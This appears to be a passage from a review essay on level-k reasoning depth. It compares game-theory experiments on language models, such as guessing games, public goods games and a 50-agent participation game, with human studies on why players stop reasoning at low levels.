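In the number game, the models identified the level-9 opponent's move almost perfectly, yet in 64 of 80 trials they answered 70 instead of 50. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as falling back to level 0, but 70 was more profitable. Similarly, 78 to 90 per cent of the auction answers were within one level of the target, as we would expect if many models had bid one point more to allow for errors. The demand game gives the models a reason to answer even further from the target.

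The models also did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent might expect them to do. DeepSeek, for example, was right in 21 per cent of those trials and 10 per cent of the others. But it may have written this kind of reasoning more often in the easier games.

### Two players over many rounds

In a repeated game, a model can also learn from what has already happened. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models play 15 small games for 30 rounds each and estimated which mix of levels 0 to 3 best fitted their choices. The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced.

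Under the standard level-k rule, the models' average levels were between 0.66 and 1.13 without a record of earlier rounds and between 1.03 and 1.54 with a full record. In another version, the models could first discuss the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model. This lowered the level of five of the six models.

These figures are low partly because the models were told to answer with a single number and no explanation, so they couldn't write out any intermediate steps. Models trained to reason before answering were already doing much better in guessing games by the end of 2024, according to *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024).

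The games also limit what *CHBench* can measure. In a game with two actions, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 can't all choose different actions. One of the games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is never a best response within a single round. A model that cooperates to keep its partner cooperating in later rounds therefore counts as level 0 or as making a mistake. The higher levels with a full record could come from deeper reasoning or from noticing what the other player usually does.

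### Larger groups over many rounds

Few experiments have tested language models in games with at least three players and many rounds. Vignesh Natarajkumar, Takayuki Ito and Rafik Hadfi describe one in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four Qwen 2.5 models played five rounds of a guessing game with numbers from 0 to 200 and a multiplier of one half. In groups of identical models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters lowered their guesses from round to round, while those with 1.5 and 3 billion hardly changed theirs.

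In a mixed group with one model of each size, the average guesses over five successive rounds were 106, 70, 38.8, 26.5 and 19.3. If every model had stayed at level 1 and used the previous round's average as its anchor, the average would have halved each round and reached 6.6. The actual decline corresponds to about 0.6 levels per round.

Each model also had to predict the group's average. The model with 3 billion parameters was off by 14 on average, compared with 19 for the one with 14 billion. These figures don't support Natarajkumar and colleagues' claim that the larger models followed the average more accurately. The smallest model's last two predictions were simply the previous round's average.

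*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* also finds shallow reasoning. Its models reasoned at levels between 0 and 1, below the usual results for people, but their guesses fell towards equilibrium over repeated rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Agents that learn from past play can eventually reach an equilibrium of the stage game just by predicting the others' next moves and responding to them. Reaching equilibrium after many rounds is therefore poor evidence of deep reasoning.

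Teo argues that a model's level stays fixed throughout a game. In Teo's main experiment, four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model play ten rounds. In each round, each copy gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, where every token pays 0.4 to each player. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in Teo's human comparison data, but the models' contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round depending on the model's size.

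The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But at four of the five randomness settings, it kept contributing as usual even when the instructions identified the last round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level associated with the type of game and don't revise it as the game goes on.

The contributions don't establish this, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they put in. In a single round, every level from 1 upwards therefore contributes nothing, just as each of those levels defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We can't infer from a steady contribution which level a model is using or whether that level has changed. The contribution may reflect a habit of cooperating, since models trained to follow instructions contributed more in the first round than models without that training. The study is also a single-author working draft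 that covers one family of models from 2024, so it is limited evidence about newer ones.

### Fifty agents and a changing price

The largest experiment, from September 2026, tests whether agents reason about one another or just continue the patterns they have seen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, had 50 agents decide in each of six rounds whether to join a shared project. An agent that joins receives

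its private value + β × the number of agents that join − the price.

The private values range from 0 to 49, and β is either 0.25 or 0.75. A higher β makes the others' decisions more important. The main results are for GPT-5. In equilibrium, all 50 agents join at the lowest of six prices, and the number who join falls by ten with each step up in price.

The agents responded too weakly to the price when they had no history. Liu, Li and colleagues take this as a sign of limited reasoning about others, and find that it gets worse as β rises. A level-k calculation shows that this can happen without any change in the agents' level. Suppose a level-0 agent expects half of the agents to join at any price. Each extra participant an agent expects makes joining worth β more, so about β more agents join. Each level of reasoning therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by β. The table shows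 how many agents drop out at each price step.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Level 2 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 agents | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Equilibrium | 10 | 10 |

The agents' responses fall between those of level 1 and level 2 for both values of β. The same shallow reasoning leaves a group much farther from equilibrium when its members depend more on one another. Level-k reasoning is consistent with these numbers, but agents could also produce them without reasoning in levels.

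Liu, Li and colleagues then presented the same six prices in different orders. The prices rose or fell steadily in some sessions and alternated between high and low in others, with swings that narrowed or widened. The equilibrium depends only on the current price, so agents that reason their way to it should do equally well in any order. The table shows how far the number of participants was typically from equilibrium.

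| Order of prices | β = 0.25, no history | β = 0.25, three rounds of history | β = 0.75, three rounds of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Jumping, narrowing swings | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Jumping, widening swings | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

Agents given a history of past rounds did best when prices followed a steady trend. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly extrapolating from those rounds, and that the benefit of history largely disappears when prices jump. Their conclusion fits the results for narrowing price swings much better than those for widening swings, where three rounds of history reduced the error from 17.2 to 3.3.

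The agents in the first column have no history and can't know the order of the prices, so all four orders should give similar results. But the errors range from 6.2 to 17.2, so something other than the history must have differed between the sessions, even if it was only chance.

Good reasoners would also have used the history. If the others are at level 1 or 2, the equilibrium choice is not the best response, and past rounds help reveal how they behave. When prices rise steadily, the last round is more informative because its price was similar. The experiment shows that the agents used past results, but it can't show that they did so instead of reasoning about one another.

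Like the guessing games, this game depends only on a total, so an agent doesn't have to work out who reasons at which level.

### The strongest models of autumn 2026

None of these experiments measured the reasoning depth of the strongest models available in autumn 2026, so the low levels found in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 do not establish a limit for current models.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) compares 39 models in games including chess, poker and bargaining. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked at or near the top in all six skills measured, including reasoning about beliefs. But a model can also win by planning well or calculating accurately, so the results don't show how many steps ahead it reasons about other players. For example, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, although Opus was stronger in most of the board games and Sol won their poker match by 118 hands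 to 82.

Another study from November, *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), shows that even a single model in a single game may not reason at the same level in both roles. It examines matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Here, one of the first player's two prizes is larger. In a sample of written answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, those for the first player matched level 1, while all ten for the second player matched level 2 because the model predicted that the first player would go for the large prize. In the standard version of this game, the second player has no reason to prefer either choice if the first chooses at random, so it has to think one step further to find one.

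In *BehaviorBench* (2026), models play several rounds of the guessing game against recorded human choices. A model that guesses 0 from the start will usually lose, so this design could separate the ability to reason from judgement about others. To test the effect of different level assignments, researchers would also have to give a model several opponents at different known levels, in a game where it matters which opponent is at which level.

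## Why do agents stop at low levels?

Like language models, people may be able to think further than their choices show. Those who stop after one or two steps may find another step not worth the effort, expect the others to stop early, or be unable to go further. Shallow reasoners may also survive in the long run because deeper ones don't earn more.

### When another step costs too much

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat thinking as an effort with a price. Write v(k) for the value of taking the kth step and c(k) for its cost. A player stops at the first level k for which

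c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

The cost of reasoning depends on the player's ability and the difficulty of the game, and its value depends only on the payoffs. The opponent doesn't matter at this stage, because working out the best reply to a given move takes the same effort whoever is playing. Beliefs about the opponent matter later, when the player decides how many steps of reasoning to use.

The player looks only one step ahead. Suppose that the first four steps cost 2, 4, 7 and 9, and that every later step costs 1 because the player has seen the pattern by then. If each step is worth 5, the player stops at level 2. If each is worth 8, the player stops at level 3, without knowing how easy the steps after the fourth would be. If each is worth 9, the player takes the fourth step and then has no reason to stop.

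Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens, worth five euro cents each. A player who chooses exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and if the numbers are equal, both players get 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent takes 20, so level 1 chooses 19, level 2 chooses 18, and so on down to the equilibrium of 11. (Without the bonus for a tie, the best reply to 11 would be 20, and the levels would start again from the top.)

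In half of the treatments, the bonus for choosing a number one below the opponent's was 80 tokens instead of 20. The best reply to each number stays the same, so each step of reasoning is no harder, but a correct step earns more. Alaoui and Penta also divided the students into two groups, by field of study in some sessions and by a test of logical reasoning in others. In the table, the stronger group is the mathematics and science students or the high scorers, and the weaker group is the humanities students or the low scorers. All students knew their own group and their opponent's.

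| Players | Opponents | Average choice, bonus of 20 | Average choice, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | Stronger group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Stronger group | Weaker group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Weaker group | Weaker group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Weaker group | Stronger group | 16.8 | 15.6 |

The larger bonus lowered the average choice in every row by 0.5 to 1.3 steps, and all four differences are statistically significant. The students saw no results until the end of the session, so they couldn't have learned from earlier games.

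But a larger bonus can lower a player's choice without any extra thinking. Suppose a player believes the opponent has a 45 per cent chance of choosing 19 and a 55 per cent chance of choosing 18. With a bonus of 20, choosing 18 earns 32.5 tokens on average and choosing 17 earns 28. With a bonus of 80, choosing 18 earns 59.5 and choosing 17 earns 61. The player should therefore switch from 18 to 17, even though their beliefs and depth of reasoning are the same.

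Students may also have expected their opponents to think harder for more money. Alaoui and Penta later tried to separate the two effects. They had 40 students play for the bonus of 80 against a number that someone else had chosen when both players had a bonus of 20. They conclude that many students take other people's incentives into account. The design does not solve the problem of mixed beliefs, because the player in the example would switch to 17 here too.

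Alaoui and Penta also find evidence in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, which they reanalyse. Two players each name a number from 180 to 300, and both receive the lower number. The player who named the higher number also pays the other a penalty. Each player wants to name a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is 180, whatever the penalty. When the penalty was 180, about 80 per cent of players chose numbers close to 180. When it was 5, about 80 per cent chose numbers close to 300.

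In the cost model, players stop early when the penalty is 5 because another step of reasoning could gain them only about 10, compared with about 360 when the penalty is 180. But a level-1 player who expects a random number would behave similarly, because the best reply falls from about 290 to 180 as the penalty rises. Alaoui and Penta accept this but point out that this explanation requires most players to be at level 1, which doesn't fit the usual findings. As with the bonus, the payoffs affect both the reward for thinking and the best reply to a given belief.

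### Expecting the others to stop early

Stopping can also be the right decision. If 30 per cent of a large group playing the two-thirds guessing game guess 50, 40 per cent guess 33.3 and 30 per cent guess 22.2, the average is 35 and the target is 23.3.

| Level | Guess | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
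| 5 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 23.3 |

Players who reason at level 2 do best, and those who reason all the way to equilibrium do worse than those who stop at level 1. Software agents also usually gain most by reasoning just one level deeper than the others.

Similarly, for the Barcelona students, the most profitable number was 17 or 18, depending on the treatment, and the equilibrium choice of 11 earned the least in nearly every treatment. The weaker group chose lower numbers than the stronger group, which counts as deeper reasoning on the usual scale. These lower choices may instead reflect worse judgement of the opponents, since a player who chooses a number far below theirs gives up tokens and rarely wins the bonus.

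If beliefs determine where people stop, they should choose differently against different opponents. With the bonus of 20, the stronger group chose numbers 0.4 higher against the weaker group than against its own, although the difference is only marginally significant. In another treatment, its members played against a number that a weaker-group student had chosen for a game within the weaker group. Their average was 18.0, significantly higher than the 17.3 against their own group. With the bonus of 80, there was no clear pattern. Alaoui and Penta suggest that once enough money was at stake, the stronger group expected the weaker group to think roughly as hard as its own members did.

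Beliefs about other players can't fully explain why agents stop at low levels, because experience should correct those beliefs. The students in Gill and Prowse's experiment saw everyone's guesses after each round, yet hardly any stayed at levels 3 and 4, which were more profitable. People have also failed the dirty-faces puzzle even when the other players were perfectly rational computers.

### Reaching the limit of one's ability

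Ring games let researchers count how many steps of reasoning people take without assuming a particular level-0 rule. In a four-player ring game, each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. Player 1 has to predict player 2, who has to predict player 3, who has to predict player 4. Player 4's payoff depends on player 1's choice, but one option is best for player 4 whatever player 1 does, so player 4 doesn't need to predict anyone.

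Everyone plays two such games from all four positions. Only player 4's payoffs differ between the games. In the version that Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, uses, the players choose between A, B and C, and the correct answers are:

| Position | Steps needed | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 1 | B | C |
| Player 3 | 2 | C | B |
| Player 2 | 3 | C | A |
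| Player 1 | 4 | B | A |

If player 4 chooses B, player 3 earns 20 from A, 8 from B and 24 from C, so C is best. If player 4 chooses C, player 3 earns 26, 36 and 28 from the same options, so B is best. Player 3's payoff table is identical in the two games, so only someone who looks at player 4's table has a reason to switch. A person who switches correctly as players 4, 3 and 2 but makes the same choice in both games as player 1 has taken three steps of reasoning.

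Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, found that 93 per cent of people took at least one step in ring games, 71 per cent at least two, 44 per cent at least three and 22 per cent at least four. The average was therefore at least 2.3 steps, compared with the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting new games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the game can distort the measured order of reasoning. Players in a ring game can see whose payoffs to look at next, which may prompt some of them to take steps they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

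Someone who stops after two steps in a ring game may be unable to take a third or may doubt that the other players will take theirs. Jin separates these cases by having player 3 move last, after seeing player 4's choice. A level-2 person in the position of player 2 still has to work through three payoff tables, but player 3 now only has to respond to a known choice. A level-2 person believes that the others respond sensibly to their own payoffs, so a wrong answer here suggests a limit on ability. For level-3 people, the test uses the position of player 1.

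Jin ran the experiment with 184 students at the University of California, Berkeley, and could classify 179 of them. In the ordinary ring games, 50 were at level 2 and 39 at level 3. Adding their choices in the sequential games gave this result:

| Level in the ordinary games | At their limit | Able to go further | Another level or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

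In Jin's data, 41 of 89 students (46 per cent) were at their limit, although Jin reports more than half in the abstract. Without the 12 students in the last column, the share is 53 per cent.

The share of correct answers at each position also suggests that ability and belief both matter. In the ordinary games, about 79 per cent of students chose correctly as player 3, which takes two steps, and 55 per cent as player 2, which takes three. In the sequential games, where player 3 moved last, about 68 per cent chose correctly as player 2. Removing the need to trust player 3's prediction closed just over half the gap, though this comparison is rough because the two sets of games used different payoffs.

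After the games, the students took a cognitive reflection test. The level-2 students who could reason further scored much better than those at their limit, which supports the distinction between the two groups. The difference was not significant at level 3. The classification also depends on allowing some errors, since 63 per cent of the students fit no level if we allow none in the eight choices of the ordinary games.

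"Limit" may be too strong a word. The students had 60 seconds for each choice and could mark cells in the payoff tables but not write anything down. With more time or a larger reward, some might have taken another step of reasoning. In Alaoui and Penta's model, an absolute limit is the special case in which no reward could justify the next step. Jin kept the rewards constant, so the experiment can't distinguish that case from one in which a larger reward would have justified the step.

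### Teaching people the missing steps

If people stop because of their beliefs about others, explaining the game to them should not change how they play against opponents who haven't heard the explanation. Alaoui and Penta tested this with 80 of the Barcelona students. After the original games, the students had a tutorial that covered the chain of best replies and why infinitely sophisticated players would choose 11. They then played again, with a bonus of 20, against people who had not had the tutorial.

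The stronger group's choices fell by 0.71 on average against opponents from their own group, and the weaker group's fell by 0.85 against opponents from theirs. The weaker group's choices fell by 1.92 against the stronger group. At least some of these students must have been at their limit before, because they still faced the same kind of opponent. The stronger group's choices against the weaker group did not change significantly, as we would expect if its members had already understood more steps than they needed.

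If the lesson about why the perfect player chooses 11 simply encouraged people to pick lower numbers, it would be hard to explain why the stronger group ignored that encouragement only when it faced the weaker group.

After the tutorial, when ability was no longer the obstacle, the students' choices depended on their beliefs about their opponents. The stronger group chose numbers 1.06 higher against the weaker group than against its own, and the weaker group chose numbers 1.14 lower against the stronger group than against its own. When the students played against others who had also received the tutorial, only 48 per cent of the stronger group and 55 per cent of the weaker group chose 11. The rest knew that the reasoning led to 11 but may not have trusted their opponents to follow it.

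*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* distinguishes thinking about what others will do from assuming that they are rational. A person in a ring game might respond to a change in player 4's payoffs, but not with the choice that would be best if everyone were rational. By the usual measure, that person stopped early. According to Jin, 47 per cent of the people in the study reasoned strategically for more steps than they assumed rationality. They had some theory of how others would play, though a change of choice could also be a sign of confusion.

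### What a measured level can reveal

Recent theory suggests that choices alone reveal less about ability than the level-k scale implies. Liu and Ziegler distinguish a player's level, which describes the player's beliefs about the opponent, from the number of rounds of reasoning about rationality the player carries out. A player with level-4 beliefs is sure to make the level-4 choice only if they carry out at least four rounds. If they carry out only two, the theory allows every action that survives two rounds of this reasoning, including the level-4 choice.

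If we assume only that players expect their opponents to be at lower levels, and leave the level-0 rule open, then in two-player games any action that is a best reply to some belief is possible at every level above 0. For example, a level-5 player might expect a level-0 opponent, who might do anything. Researchers can therefore infer a level from a choice only if they make further assumptions, most importantly about level 0.

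In the usual models, players also cannot reason about someone who reasons more deeply than they do. A player who can take two steps can follow an opponent who takes one, but not one who takes five. Alaoui and Penta, as well as Jin, assume that a player facing a deeper reasoner takes as many steps as possible and acts on the last one.

Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, test whether people do something other than reason in steps. Participants chose an action in each of several two-player games and then stated how much each game was worth to them. In one game, the opponent had an option that was best whatever the participant did. In another, the participant had to work out the opponent's move step by step. The researchers set the payoffs so that anyone who reasoned in steps and believed the opponent to be rational would value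 the second game more. Someone who believed the opponent to be rational but couldn't predict the move in the second game might prefer the first, where the opponent's choice was obvious.

Halevy and colleagues found that about half of the choices did not fit the step-by-step model, even though they used a very permissive version of it. Among participants who believed that their opponent was rational, 64 per cent of choices did not fit. So many people may not have a level at which they stop, because they aren't reasoning step by step.

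It is less clear that agents stop reasoning in steps because the opponent is too clever for them. Each participant faced a doctoral student in economics and an undergraduate, and about 72 per cent took the same approach to both. Around 12 per cent reasoned in steps only against the undergraduate, as we would expect if the doctoral student were harder to predict, but around 16 per cent did so only against the doctoral student.

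### Why shallow reasoners may survive

If deeper reasoners always earned more, people might be expected to learn or evolve to reason deeply. Arad and Rubinstein's original version of the 11–20 game, which has no bonus for a tie, shows how several levels can do equally well. Suppose that players meet opponents at random from this population:

| Level | Number chosen | Share of the population | Average tokens earned |
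|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 19 | 10% | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 15% | 20 |
| 3 | 17 | 20% | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 25% | 20 |

A level-3 player, for example, receives 17 tokens and has a 15 per cent chance of winning 20 more, for an average of 20. A newcomer at level 6 would choose 14 and average only 19. Nobody gains by reasoning more or less deeply, and if deeper reasoning takes any extra effort, the shallow players do better once that effort is counted. This result depends on the rules. With the bonus for a tie, players who all choose 11 earn 21 each, and none of them can get more than 20 by switching.

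*Evolution of Smartn Players* (Stahl, 1993) presents an early model of competition between players who reason to different depths. In this model, players who always use the same strategy do no worse than clever ones if that strategy happens to be a good one, without having to work it out.

In *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) finds that lower levels survive alongside higher ones under plausible conditions. The result also holds in a learning model where each level starts from the average of past play, as in Nagel's repeated guessing game. In an earlier draft, Mohlin (2009) concludes that evolution doesn't generally lead to equilibrium play in unfamiliar games, and that the types that survive together are relatively unsophisticated.

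New situations can favour players who think about others. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) compare two kinds of player in a world where the number of possible games keeps growing. One kind learns each game separately through repetition. The other learns what its opponents want and can use that knowledge in new games. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012) illustrates the difference with vervet monkeys. A monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. It may understand what the others will believe, or it may just be repeating a call that has worked before. If it is just repeating the call, it would be less able to adapt the trick to a new setting.

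This is a good argument for the first step of reasoning about others, but it doesn't show that a fourth or fifth step helps as much. In the simulations in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, agents gained clearly from the first two steps but little from the third.

### Do more agents push the level down?

Dai and colleagues expect agents to reason at lower levels when there are three or more. The cost explanation supports this if agents try to find the right level assignment. The table shows how many yes-or-no answers an agent needs to identify one assignment. It uses the earlier counts, in which the other agents may have any lower levels and any beliefs.

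| Level | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

If each further step of reasoning were worth the effort of working out five answers, and this effort were the only limit on depth, an agent would stop at level 3 in a group of three and at level 2 in a group of four, but would never stop in a pair. This prediction no longer follows if the agent assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below it, although computing time can still grow with group size unless the agent stores its results.

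Alaoui and Penta's model has only two players, and they warn against comparing depth across games that are not equally difficult. For example, higher stakes in chess than in the 11–20 game are not enough reason to expect deeper reasoning in chess. Adding players can also change the value of another step of reasoning. If a group competes for one fixed prize, each member's chance of winning falls as the group grows, so people might think less even if the problem were no harder.

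Whether beliefs about others lead players to stop at lower levels in larger groups depends on the game. Suppose a plan works only if everyone else takes at least two steps of reasoning, and each person has a 71 per cent chance of doing so, as in Kneeland's experiment. If people reason independently, the plan works 71 per cent of the time with one other player, 50 per cent with two and 5 per cent with nine. A player in a large group has good reason not to rely on the others' reasoning. In the guessing game, by contrast, only the average matters. The mixed population described earlier has an expected average of 35 whether it contains ten people or a thousand, so players have no reason to stop sooner in a larger group.

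Larger groups should lower the level agents reach if the limit is on how many people they can keep in mind, but not if it is a fixed number of steps. Ring games have four players, but each step of reasoning involves only one more person. Measured levels in these games are higher than in most other experiments, which suggests that extra players need not lower the level if it is clear whom to think about next. Selection does not lead to a general prediction, because the reward for depth depends on the game and on the levels already present in the population.

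Larger groups were less successful at multi-step reasoning in only one of the experiments on group size, Chan's dirty-faces game, in which players have to reason about particular people. Larger groups came closer to equilibrium in a guessing game, and group size had no reliable effect in the Mod Game.
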